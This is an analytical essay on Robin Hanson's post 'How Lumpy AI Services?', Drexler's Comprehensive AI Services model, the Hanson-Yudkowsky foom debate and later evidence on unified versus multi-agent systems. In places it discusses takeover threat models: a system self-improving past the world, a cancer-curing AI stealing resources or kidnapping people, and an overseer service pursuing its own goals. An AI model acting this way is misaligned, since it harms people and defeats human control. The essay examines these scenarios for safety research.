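# Robin Hanson's "How Lumpy AI Services?" and whether AI capability will be concentrated

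## What Hanson's post argues and what it answers

On 14 February 2019 the economist Robin Hanson published *How Lumpy AI Services?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asks whether powerful future AI will be one large thing that can do nearly everything, or many smaller things that work and trade with one another. He uses "lumpiness" to mean how much a total consists of a few large pieces rather than many small ones. For example, a year's rain is lumpier if it falls in three storms than if it falls as daily drizzle.

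Hanson teaches at George Mason University and has written about the future of AI for many years. His post responds to Eric Drexler's roughly 200-page report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler is known for his work on nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute, he introduced its concepts in a 1981 journal article and the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He wrote the AI report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In much of that discussion, people assumed that advanced AI would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that could do nearly any task and would pursue open-ended goals of its own. Drexler's alternative is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which many AI services, including services that build new ones, collectively provide general capability.

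### The services model

An AI service is an AI system that does a particular job, producing a bounded result with a bounded amount of time, computing power and other resources. Translating a page is one example. The client can also be another program, as when a service recognises pedestrians for the part of a self-driving car that plans its path. Large services use smaller ones, and Drexler expects the resulting structure to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which leaves open how big the individual services are.

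He then distinguishes two abilities that the word "intelligence" usually covers, a child's capacity to learn and an expert's ability to solve problems with what he already knows. The two go together in people, but an expert whom a drug prevented from forming long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer learns. This is useful for a fleet of self-driving cars, because a central development process can learn from all the cars' experience at once. Every car then downloads the result, so none has to rewrite itself.

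The same separation applies to AI research, where the model departs furthest from the usual story. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit. That includes the parts of AI research that people still do, so all of AI research can eventually be automated. The research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, building benchmarks, improving training algorithms and searching for better network architectures, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. A better search service yields better components, which go into better research services, so each improvement helps produce the next, possibly very fast. Each system in the loop can remain a stable product built by other systems. Drexler therefore accepts that an "intelligence explosion" could happen, but denies that it has to happen inside one agent.

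Generality comes from services that develop new services. Drexler pictures the space of all tasks as a surface and the services as tiles on it. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet. Development services fill gaps on demand, though this takes time and computation. The tiles can cover the whole surface whatever their sizes, which is why Drexler treats "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

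Drexler argues that services are safer because their tasks are bounded. If developers optimise a system hard to do one task with few resources, they remove computation that does not serve the task, and planning to take over the world would be waste. People can also inspect what passes between services, even if the inside of each is opaque, and can set one service to criticise another's proposals. But Drexler grants that no sharp line divides safe services from unsafe agents, that services could help malicious users or build a dangerous agent, and that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He claims that highly capable services can come first, and that an AGI agent would then add little of practical value.

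A bounded task can draw on broad knowledge. A superhuman translator, for example, would benefit from knowing psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry, even though its job would still be to turn one text into another.

Drexler takes a harder case, curing cancer, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who warned that a superintelligent system given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research is already divided into many tasks and can stay that way. Different services would model biological systems, develop laboratory techniques, carry out experiments, compare research proposals and manage projects. People would decide what to fund, what to test in living subjects and what to give to patients, as law and ethics already require. Other services would tell them how a plan would affect humans and predict which parts they might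 reject, so that they could focus their limited attention where it was needed.

In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a review of the report, the blogger Peter McCluskey guessed that all this checking would delay a cure compared with using an AGI agent, "maybe by hours, maybe by months". He expected most people to accept the delay. He could think of no realistic case in which such a delay would give developers a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but he found the cure example close enough to be unsettling.

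### Where the model came from

The design seemed to Hanson to build on "agoric computing", which Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller had proposed in 1988. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes software whose modules charge one another for memory, processor time and services, and pass the cost on to whomever they serve. No module can read or tamper with the contents of another, which Miller and Drexler compared to property rights.

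Miller and Drexler's paper also bears directly on the question Hanson raised three decades later. They borrowed from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. The usual answer is that trading has costs, including negotiation, accounting and building trust. For very small pieces of software, these costs would far exceed any gain from trade, so Miller and Drexler expected small modules to group into "firms" that use simple internal rules and trade with the outside. On this view, the right size for a piece of a computing system depends on these costs and can change as they do.

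The other precedent is Drexler's change of position on nanotechnology. He first described it as using machines that copy themselves, and the prospect of runaway copying, or "grey goo", alarmed the public. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. In a passage that Hanson quotes, McCluskey wrote that Drexler had taken the "self-" out of self-replication and, with CAIS, was now taking it out of self-improvement. The researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, drew the same parallel in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). The parallel is more useful for explaining where CAIS came from than for supporting it. McCluskey noted that the safer nanotechnology design had few drawbacks, so developers had a clear reason to prefer it, whereas nobody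 could yet tell what developers would give up by forgoing AGI agents.

### The post, step by step

Hanson's own argument starts a long way from software.

1. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would naturally concentrate. A monopolist would dominate each industry, and the monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people still find this plausible, and they worry less about small firms, whose actions seem easier to see and which competition holds in check.
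2. Many people who worry about AI fear something similar: a few powerful AGI agents, with opaque beliefs and values, that take over the world. Such an agent might arise suddenly through "foom", a fast, local process of self-improvement that takes one initially small AI system far past the rest of the world.
3. Hanson has long doubted foom, notably in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the ground that innovation is rarely so lumpy.
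4. Drexler makes a somewhat similar argument about tasks. If powerful AI consists of many specific services, often from separate firms, each has too narrow a job for there to be much risk that it would take over the world to get the job done.
5. Drexler's critics (Hanson quotes McCluskey, Ngo and the AI researcher Rohin Shah) seem to agree with him that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides. They differ in suspecting that efficiency may favour large services anyway, ones that would be costly to split up and frightening if the wrong values drove them.
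6. The same suspicion is a standard part of the fear of giant firms, which people expect to grow through economies of scale as well as through collusion and political influence. Economists have studied at length what makes firms large or small, including when a firm should make a thing and when it should buy it. Most scholars, according to Hanson, do not think that unregulated firms would become huge.
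7. If the danger lies in letting the firms that supply AI services grow very large, the priority should be to reduce the other factors, many of them matters of law and regulation, that already encourage large technology firms.
8. Writers on AI risk too often treat this history as irrelevant. They imagine AI as "a glorious new shiny unified thing", Hanson complains, and forget how badly people have overestimated the ease of making huge firms and large unstructured programs.

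McCluskey had wondered whether people underrate CAIS as they once underrated markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. He gave the idea little weight because Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two leading voices on AI risk, did not seem prone to that mistake. In the last and most heated step of his argument, Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to rely on two particular people's ability to resist bias. The complaint is fair, but a bias among those who expect large systems would not show that systems will be small.

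Hanson also does not say how large AI services will be. He concedes that machine learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but argues that even the best of them have a good deal of it, and that systems of much wider scope will need more. He adds that particular technologies have become more or less integrated many times without revealing any general trend. His argument shifts the burden of proof onto those who expect one unified system, but it is not a forecast of many small ones.

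### Three quantities under one word

The post is hard to read largely because "lumpy" can refer to three separate quantities. *Innovation lumpiness* is how much of the value of research comes from a few large advances. *Task lumpiness* is how wide a range of tasks one AI system can do more efficiently than several could. *Firm concentration* is the share of a market that its few largest firms supply.

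Any of these can be high while the others are low. A laboratory might build a single system for every purpose through many small improvements. A great discovery might appear in an open journal, and many companies might use it to build narrow products. Or one company might own all the narrow services. Drexler allowed for this last case, writing that fast progress on proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competing groups and in effect centralise strong capabilities in a leader. But he held that the centralisation of organisations and the architecture of tasks are "only loosely coupled", so the work inside the leading organisation could still divide into separate services.

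Hanson's February 2019 post is mainly about the size of services and of firms, though readers who know him from the quarrel over foom may take it for the same argument because the vocabulary is similar. Asya Bergal interviewed him later that year for the research group AI Impacts, and in her account, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), lumpiness is about whether AI advances by a few big improvements or by a slow and steady trickle. The February post gives that argument one sentence, as something he has "argued in the past". Hanson then remarks that Drexler "talks about task lumpiness, not innovation lumpiness", and spends the rest of the post on services and firms.

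Because of this distinction, different evidence would count against Hanson and Drexler. A sudden leap in ability from one discovery would count against Hanson's doubts about foom, but it would leave open whether translation and chip design belong in the same system. If a single model did both jobs better and more cheaply than two specialised ones, that would count against Drexler's view, even if the model had been developed in small steps.

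Hanson moves quickly from the second quantity to the third. Drexler's critics fear a service that does too much, but Hanson's policy advice is about firms that have grown too big. Breaking up a supplier would not make its models any narrower, and one firm could still sell every service even if a rule kept each of them narrow. To connect the two worries, Hanson would need a further premise, perhaps that tasks which one system does best will also end up with one owner, and he does not argue for it. His advice is conditional, applying "if the worry is" about large firms, which was not the main worry of Drexler's critics.

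## How large single advances in AI are

Hanson's older argument, about the size of innovations, responds to a particular account of how foom would happen. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of it. In this account, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software architecture and applies it to its own system. The improved system then helps the team find further innovations at an increasing pace, until the team and system together are more powerful than the rest of the world.

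For one laboratory to gain a runaway lead, its advance must be large and rivals must be slow to copy it. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that is worth twelve months of the field's ordinary progress and also doubles the speed of its research. If rivals copy the method after three months, they gain the same twelve months at once, and the laboratory keeps only the three extra months of progress it made while working at double speed. If copying takes two years, it keeps two extra years of progress and has probably found several more methods by then. A method worth one week that does not speed up research gives a lead of only one week, even if nobody ever copies it. A runaway lead therefore requires the laboratory to finish each round of improvement before rivals copy the previous one.

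### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the exchanges in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky thought that a few events had mattered far more than everything between them, with the origin of life as the extreme case. In *The First World Takeover* (2008), he pointed out that the first molecule to copy itself had no partners with which to share or trade improvements, and that everything now alive descends from it. He also distinguished the things that get improved from the process that improves them. Natural selection shaped cats, for example, but cats don't change how it works. Scientists improve their instruments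 and theories, but their brains are much the same as human brains were before farming. On the rare occasions when the improving process itself changed, as it did with sexual reproduction, everything afterwards moved faster. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be changing that process all the time.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to an investor reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects money linearly, y = mt, while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth, since dy/dt = my gives y = e^(mt). He expected an AI's research on itself either to stall, because improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to accelerate rapidly. He thought gradual growth on a human timescale was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

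One reader pointed out to Yudkowsky that m can take any value, so the bond equation doesn't separate a fast takeoff from a slow one. Another asked how he could rule out a takeoff lasting six months while admitting that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but it supports his claim only if the range of gentle outcomes is narrow, and the equation gives no reason to think so. It gives steady exponential growth at every positive m, and the value of m has to come from evidence. It also doesn't show who will grow, since a whole world economy that reinvests its output follows the same curve.

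Yudkowsky argued separately that gains would compound in the system that made them, because a system would find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that one could not use what another had learned. Even two copies of the same program, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form concepts that were "effectively written in a different language". Improvements to a program's code would be just as hard to trade. Yudkowsky added that people would be in trouble even if AIs did share everything with one another. Human brains still could not take the upgrades, so a worldwide takeoff could leave humanity behind as surely as a local one.

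Hanson relied on research into economic growth and tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes in how people think drive the great accelerations in growth, writing should have produced farming, and science should have produced industry. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson thought it more plausible that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry came from the growth of networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

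He also expected AI designs to converge. In *Shared AI Wins*, posted on 6 December 2008, he observed that new technologies begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" (some early cars were steam-powered) and then settle on a standard. Teams that share the standard can build on one another's work, and they usually beat loners who start from scratch. He argued that AI would also need far more knowledge than one small team could supply. His example was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand.

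### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became a test case for the debate. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games or hand-designed features. It used one neural network, ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and passed the best human players after three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better as a result, although such knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains. One laboratory had pulled ahead without buying components from a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. No program had improved its own design in that time, so he concluded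 that even self-improvement was unnecessary for a rapid rise.

He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He also suggested that others might be unable to build the same program because Google had chips nobody else could get, because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. Either would make copying harder, but neither is a secret insight of the kind the local takeoff story describes, and competitors can buy chips and hire engineers.

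Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that it did not show that a few such tools could do most of the work in an economy, because useful software usually combines many of them in complicated ways.

In *How Different AGI Software*, another response to Yudkowsky about Go, Hanson compared firms with nations. A firm can gain a lot from one secret innovation in one product. A nation combines the work of thousands of teams, so single innovations make little difference to it, and it would seriously harm itself by shutting out other nations' ideas. Hanson likened a Go program, with its narrow range, to a product, and software able to do nearly every mental task in an economy to a nation. He expected such software to develop as steadily as a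 nation does. He said a dataset of software projects could change his mind if it showed unusually broad and lumpy gains in some group of AI programs.

A reader commenting on that post gave a small piece of such data, about the program that beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program gained about 400 rating points in its last year of development. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were small. This progress was lumpy, since two changes supplied roughly two fifths of it, but the program's win did not come from any single discovery.

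### What one large advance can show

In March 2018, Hanson argued that one terror attack as large as 9/11, or one great earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of attacks or earthquakes are distributed. He applied the same reasoning to the sizes of AI advances, where one big gain should not change the estimate much either, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

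An invented example shows when Hanson is right. Suppose the values of advances follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, measures how lumpy progress is. The most valuable fraction p of advances holds a share Φ(σ − z) of the total value. In this formula, z is the point on a standard bell curve that only a fraction p exceeds, and Φ gives the proportion of that curve below any point. The formula works because weighting each advance by its value moves the bell curve σ standard deviations to the right. For the top 1%, z is about 2.33.

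| σ (illustration) | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 2% |

Even in the second row, most of the value lies outside the top 1%. Both rows therefore fit the observation that most value comes from less spectacular advances, but a team that made a top advance would gain far more in the second row.

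Suppose an observer sees an advance twenty times as valuable as the median one. About one advance in 740 is that large if σ is 1, and about one in 15 if σ is 2. If the observer had picked the advance at random, it would favour the lumpier world, where σ is 2, by roughly fifty to one. But people noticed AlphaGo Zero because it was large. Among a thousand advances, the chance of finding at least one worth twenty times the median is about 74% if σ is 1 and almost 100% if σ is 2, so finding one is only weak evidence about σ. The number of such advances is much stronger evidence, because we would expect one or two in a thousand if σ is 1 and about 67 if σ is 2. Hanson was right that a single conspicuous success is weak evidence of lumpiness, and settling the dispute requires data on many advances.

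### The citation test

Yudkowsky had asked on a podcast with the writer Sam Harris what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". In a March 2018 post, Hanson proposed a test for which he thought the data already existed.

Hanson assumes that larger advances attract more citations. Fields differ in how much their authors cite, so comparing them requires dividing each paper's citation count, c, by the average for its discipline and year, c₀. A review in *Science*, which Hanson quotes, reports that the distribution of c/c₀ follows the same lognormal curve in most disciplines. If machine learning advanced in larger jumps than other fields, its citations should be more unequal than this curve predicts. Hanson thought the data would show this even if the field had become unusual only in the previous five years. He predicted that machine learning would look much like other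 fields.

A few days later Hanson added the caveat that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the absolute size of its contribution. Every field has a first, a second and a hundredth most important paper, so citations would then follow the same curve in every field, even if some fields were lumpier than others. He thought this unlikely and asked for clear evidence that fields do vary. He also suggested checking whether patent values and citations are more unequal in computing and AI than elsewhere.

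The passage from *Science* describes a model in which papers that already have many citations attract more, this effect fades as a paper ages, and each paper has its own appeal. If citing habits produce much of the inequality in citations, fields could share a curve because their researchers cite in similar ways, whatever the size of the advances. A typical curve for machine learning would then be weaker evidence for Hanson than he supposed, though an unusual one would still count against him because he had predicted otherwise.

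One of Hanson's readers raised a different problem, using the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each added nothing to the achievable explosive yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citation counts could be modest for every one of those steps and so not reflect the jump in what the finished device could do.

The post contains no citation figures for machine learning. Eighteen months later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson again relied on the general finding that citation inequality is the same across fields and periods. His test starts from that finding and requires comparing recent machine learning with the common curve, but he did not give that comparison there.

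Hanson explained in that conversation why lumpiness matters for timing. Suppose AI will arrive in one jump and the average wait is two centuries. The chance that it comes next year is then about one in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If progress instead consists of many small steps, the total time varies much less, and AI is very unlikely to arrive long before the average date. At the time, Hanson believed that human-level AI was at least a century away. But steady progress alone doesn't justify that estimate, because many small steps can also come quickly.

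### Evidence on speed

Yudkowsky later judged that AI had developed even further in the direction he argued for than he had expected. He had not expected such simple architectures to produce systems that generalise, or their abilities to grow so fast with added computing power. He also concluded that if systems can reach or pass human ability without improving themselves, AI might spend some time at interesting levels of ability before any runaway process begins. This weakens part of his original story.

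The role of computing power complicates Yudkowsky's claim to have won. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scores the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, cites Yudkowsky's estimate that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. As evidence against this, the reviewer cites AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. Its builders wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network within a week than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. On this point the reviewer sides with Hanson, who had said that successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously.

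Others have since taken up the argument about speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the gradualist case made by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and that developers would already be using the mediocre kind. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

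Yudkowsky answered by pointing to human evolution, in which modest changes to the brains of apelike ancestors led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, so easy gains went unrealized until they arose by chance. AI companies look for useful abilities deliberately and should find such gains as they become available. This is a good reason to expect fewer sudden jumps, but not to expect slow growth.

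In *Foom Update*, Hanson (2022) granted that simple designs trained on very large datasets had performed impressively across a wide range of tasks. But these systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", so he saw no reason to think foom more likely than he had before. His observation about the systems of 2022 counts against the prediction that self-improvement would drive the rise in AI abilities, but not against Yudkowsky's later point that abilities can climb quickly without self-improvement.

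### Evidence on whether progress stays local

Hanson's predictions about sharing have done better than his predictions about speed. Most developers now use neural networks, and many use one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observes, an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, and developers routinely build new systems on what an existing network has learned. They can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky had expected the contents of one AI system to be almost unreadable to another.

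The transformer also shows that a large advance can move the whole field forward, rather than concentrate capability in one company, if everyone can copy it. The transformer was a large step by any ordinary standard, which counts against the view that AI consists only of small advances. But its inventors published it, and other companies used it to build systems that competed with Google's.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc, which he thought promising and Yudkowsky dismissed. Modern systems learn from data without importing Cyc's facts. Hanson also thought that emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than other forms of AI to arrive first. The reviewer credited Yudkowsky on both questions but still judged that Hanson had done a little better overall.

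Dependence on hardware makes it less likely that a small team could take off unnoticed. If its system needs much more computing power, buying, renting or stealing that power takes time and may attract attention. In 2022 Hanson also pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. He called this only weak evidence against a future in which one system is far ahead, and the comparison covered only the leading systems at that time.

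Hanson's later statements put more weight on secrecy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to one of them, quotes his point that a venture in the middle of such an explosion must "prevent other ventures from using its key innovation". The critic answered that a superintelligent system could build a productive economy of its own, whatever the human economy looked like. A commenter pointed out that the system becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its superintelligence cannot explain how it got through the early stages. Someone else replied that developers have no good measures of dangerous abilities and no automatic stops in training, and might not notice what was happening. But the same person worried that employees who did not share a cautious laboratory's concerns might leave for a competitor and take the new architecture with them, which would end the laboratory's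 monopoly on the technology and make it harder to control.

Hanson has put the probability of the full scenario at much less than one percent. He argues that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so all three together must be rarer still. The argument is weaker if the conditions tend to occur together. If each had a probability of 10%, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand if they were independent, but one in a hundred if every very lumpy advance were also broad. An AI that was good at AI research might well be both very lumpy and broad.

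## How many tasks one AI service does

Drexler's services could together cover every task whether each one was wide or narrow, so their width must depend on its advantages and drawbacks. A wide service can learn once what several narrow ones would each have to learn. For example, a translator and a legal assistant both need to understand English, and developers who train two systems pay for that twice. A wide service also loses less information in handovers, since any message from one system to another leaves something out. But a large system costs more to run on an easy job, is harder to test, and can't serve as an independent check on itself.

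### Training the whole or joining the parts

Rohin Shah's objection was mainly about performance. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah argued from deep learning that if developers can train one system end to end, from raw input to final output, it will work better than a system with a designed structure. In end-to-end training, an error in the output adjusts every part of the network, so the parts can learn to pass on useful information that a designer didn't think to specify. Shah saw end-to-end systems doing better in computer vision and language processing, and thought robotics was following. He still expected services to arrive before AGI, because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks.

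Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted parts of the reply. Drexler argued that end-to-end training had succeeded in narrow systems, whose components form a chain from one input to one output. A broad system would be a wide network with many such chains. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links with one another, so training them as one task would gain little. He thought these links were sparse by nature, not only because human minds are limited. He also said that any mechanism that could integrate skills inside one opaque agent could integrate services. Services could exchange learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret, and developers could jointly train services that often worked together.

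Shah granted that structured systems cope better with situations unlike their training data. He suspected that the sparse links did reflect human limits, but admitted he didn't know how to argue the point further. He had a stronger answer about integration, which was that services lose the clear interfaces that were supposed to make them safer when they train together and exchange unreadable vectors. Drexler's services can match a unified system's efficiency this way, but they lose some of the transparency that was his reason for preferring them.

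One reader of the exchange proposed connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, training both, and seeing whether the connections grow strong. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment. The later success of models trained on broad collections of text suggests that tasks, at least those people do in language, overlap more than Drexler supposed.

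Hanson is probably right that systems that do a wider range of tasks will need more internal structure, but such structure doesn't divide a system into services that someone could test, replace or buy separately. Richard Ngo argued similarly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that if a service doesn't have to perform a specific, known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, even though the combination would still be a person.

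Two years later Shah refined his claim. He now thought that for any task, there is some amount of data, model size and computing power above which an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one, at least in situations like those it trained on. Harder tasks need more of all three. As these resources grow, he expected end-to-end systems to take over one task after another, while structured systems handle the hardest tasks that anyone can yet automate. He thought this would continue until AI was slightly past human level. If he is right, structured systems at the frontier are no evidence for Drexler's view, because both men expect them. A structured system that kept its lead on some task as models grew would be better evidence.

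### Tasks that resist division

Ngo saw a dilemma for Drexler. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide among services was writing the critique itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how one that understood it would pass its understanding to another that wrote essays. He claimed that people don't know enough about thinking to design the best modules, so developers who insist on modules that people can understand will lose to developers who don't. He did not claim that advanced AI would lack modules.

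Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, merging them would be cheaper, and cheaper still if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. At that point, he thought, developers would have built the AGI that everyone was worried about. Drexler's answer to Shah, that several services can call on one shared component, also applies here. That works well for speech recognition, which has an obvious output, but less well for an overall impression of somebody's ideas.

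Even when a task is divided among services, something has to combine their work. Ngo imagined an overseer, a service trained to combine the others for any new task. It would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning, and it might need training over very long periods to learn to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

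Peter McCluskey, who had worried that human checks on subtasks would cause delays, was less sure how much modules would help. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he wrote that dividing software into modules normally makes it easier to build, but that this seems to matter less in machine learning, where systems often relearn from scratch what they could have delegated. He added that most products combine machine learning with a lot of ordinary software, which still benefits from modules. He also worried that AI developers might work faster without the readable connections between components that help human developers.

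### Paying once for many tasks

In 2019, Drexler's picture seemed to match what companies were building. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex essay about his report, pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and said there was no reason to write one that did both jobs. The cost of training later became a reason to combine jobs in one AI.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He read the report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. That is reasonable when training is cheap, but very wasteful when it is expensive. In his hypothetical example, developers could automate tasks separately for $1 trillion per task, or spend $999 billion once on general intelligence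 and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Tasks automated | Trained separately | Adapted from one general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, and every later one costs a thousandth as much with the general model. Barnett concluded that the world would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. He called this one big innovation lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

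The example shows task lumpiness, because the saving comes from sharing one cost across many tasks. The saving would be just as large if the $999 billion had paid for a thousand small discoveries instead of one great one. An innovation lump would also require that the money buy almost nothing useful until nearly all of it is spent. If a $100 billion model could already do some of the tasks, automation would spread as spending rose.

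Barnett partly accepted this. He noted that generality had increased with each of OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected it to keep rising smoothly. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would need between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times as much training compute as one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. If compute doubled every six months, as it did in the years before 2020, that increase would take roughly 8 to 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time, but the change would still come through a series of models.

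The number of automated tasks could still jump, as Shah explained in his Alignment Newsletter, because almost all tasks may require near-human levels of the same few underlying abilities. When AI reached those levels, it would overtake people at many tasks at about the same time, even if each ability had been improving steadily. Barnett's sudden automation and Hanson's small innovations could therefore both happen.

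Drexler reassessed his report in the same year. He had imagined a separate specialised system for each service, but now saw one general technology translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he held that the services model still fitted well, because developers adapt general models to focused roles through further training or instructions. Barnett also expected some specialisation, since large models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translation will want the smallest model that translates acceptably, while one that wants an AI chief executive may need the most general model it can get.

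*ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objected to this view on the grounds that many copies of one model are not many different AIs. The copies of ChatGPT were identical and did not persist independently, and people who feared a single AI had always assumed that it could copy itself. This is a good objection to counting copies as separate systems, because they share abilities and probably flaws. But copies can still have separate roles. One may translate a page while another reviews a contract, each with its own inputs, permissions and stopping point. Drexler's revised claim is about those roles. It is easier to defend than his earlier expectation but less informative, because it is compatible with a single model that does everything.

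### Dividing work among agents

Developers now often run several instances of a general model as a team of agents that plan, use tools and message one another. Researchers can therefore measure when dividing a task helps.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The researchers attribute this to a "coordination tax", because members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent can look back at everything it has done. This tax resembles the trading costs in Miller and Drexler's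 1988 paper.

Adding agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, they will exceed 45% on more tasks, which fits Shah's expectation that unified systems will gradually take over. But the threshold is only a tendency, because the statistical model behind it explains just over a third of the variation in performance.

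Some reported advantages of teams come from extra computing power. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent and the study also reported results for repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and take a vote. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, five agents debating reached 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%.

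Debate also takes more compute than the number of calls suggests. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls to the model, but in the second round each also reads the other four answers. If prompts and answers are equally long, the debate takes as much compute as twenty single attempts, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula. If all the agents start with the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer and can only help them make better use of what they already have. Agents with different evidence could in principle learn from one another, but in an experiment that divided the evidence among them, the debaters did worse than random guessing.

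Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same reasoning budget. Their theory predicts that teams will catch up when a single agent uses a long context poorly. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that one agent and a three-role team tied at 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times as much compute.

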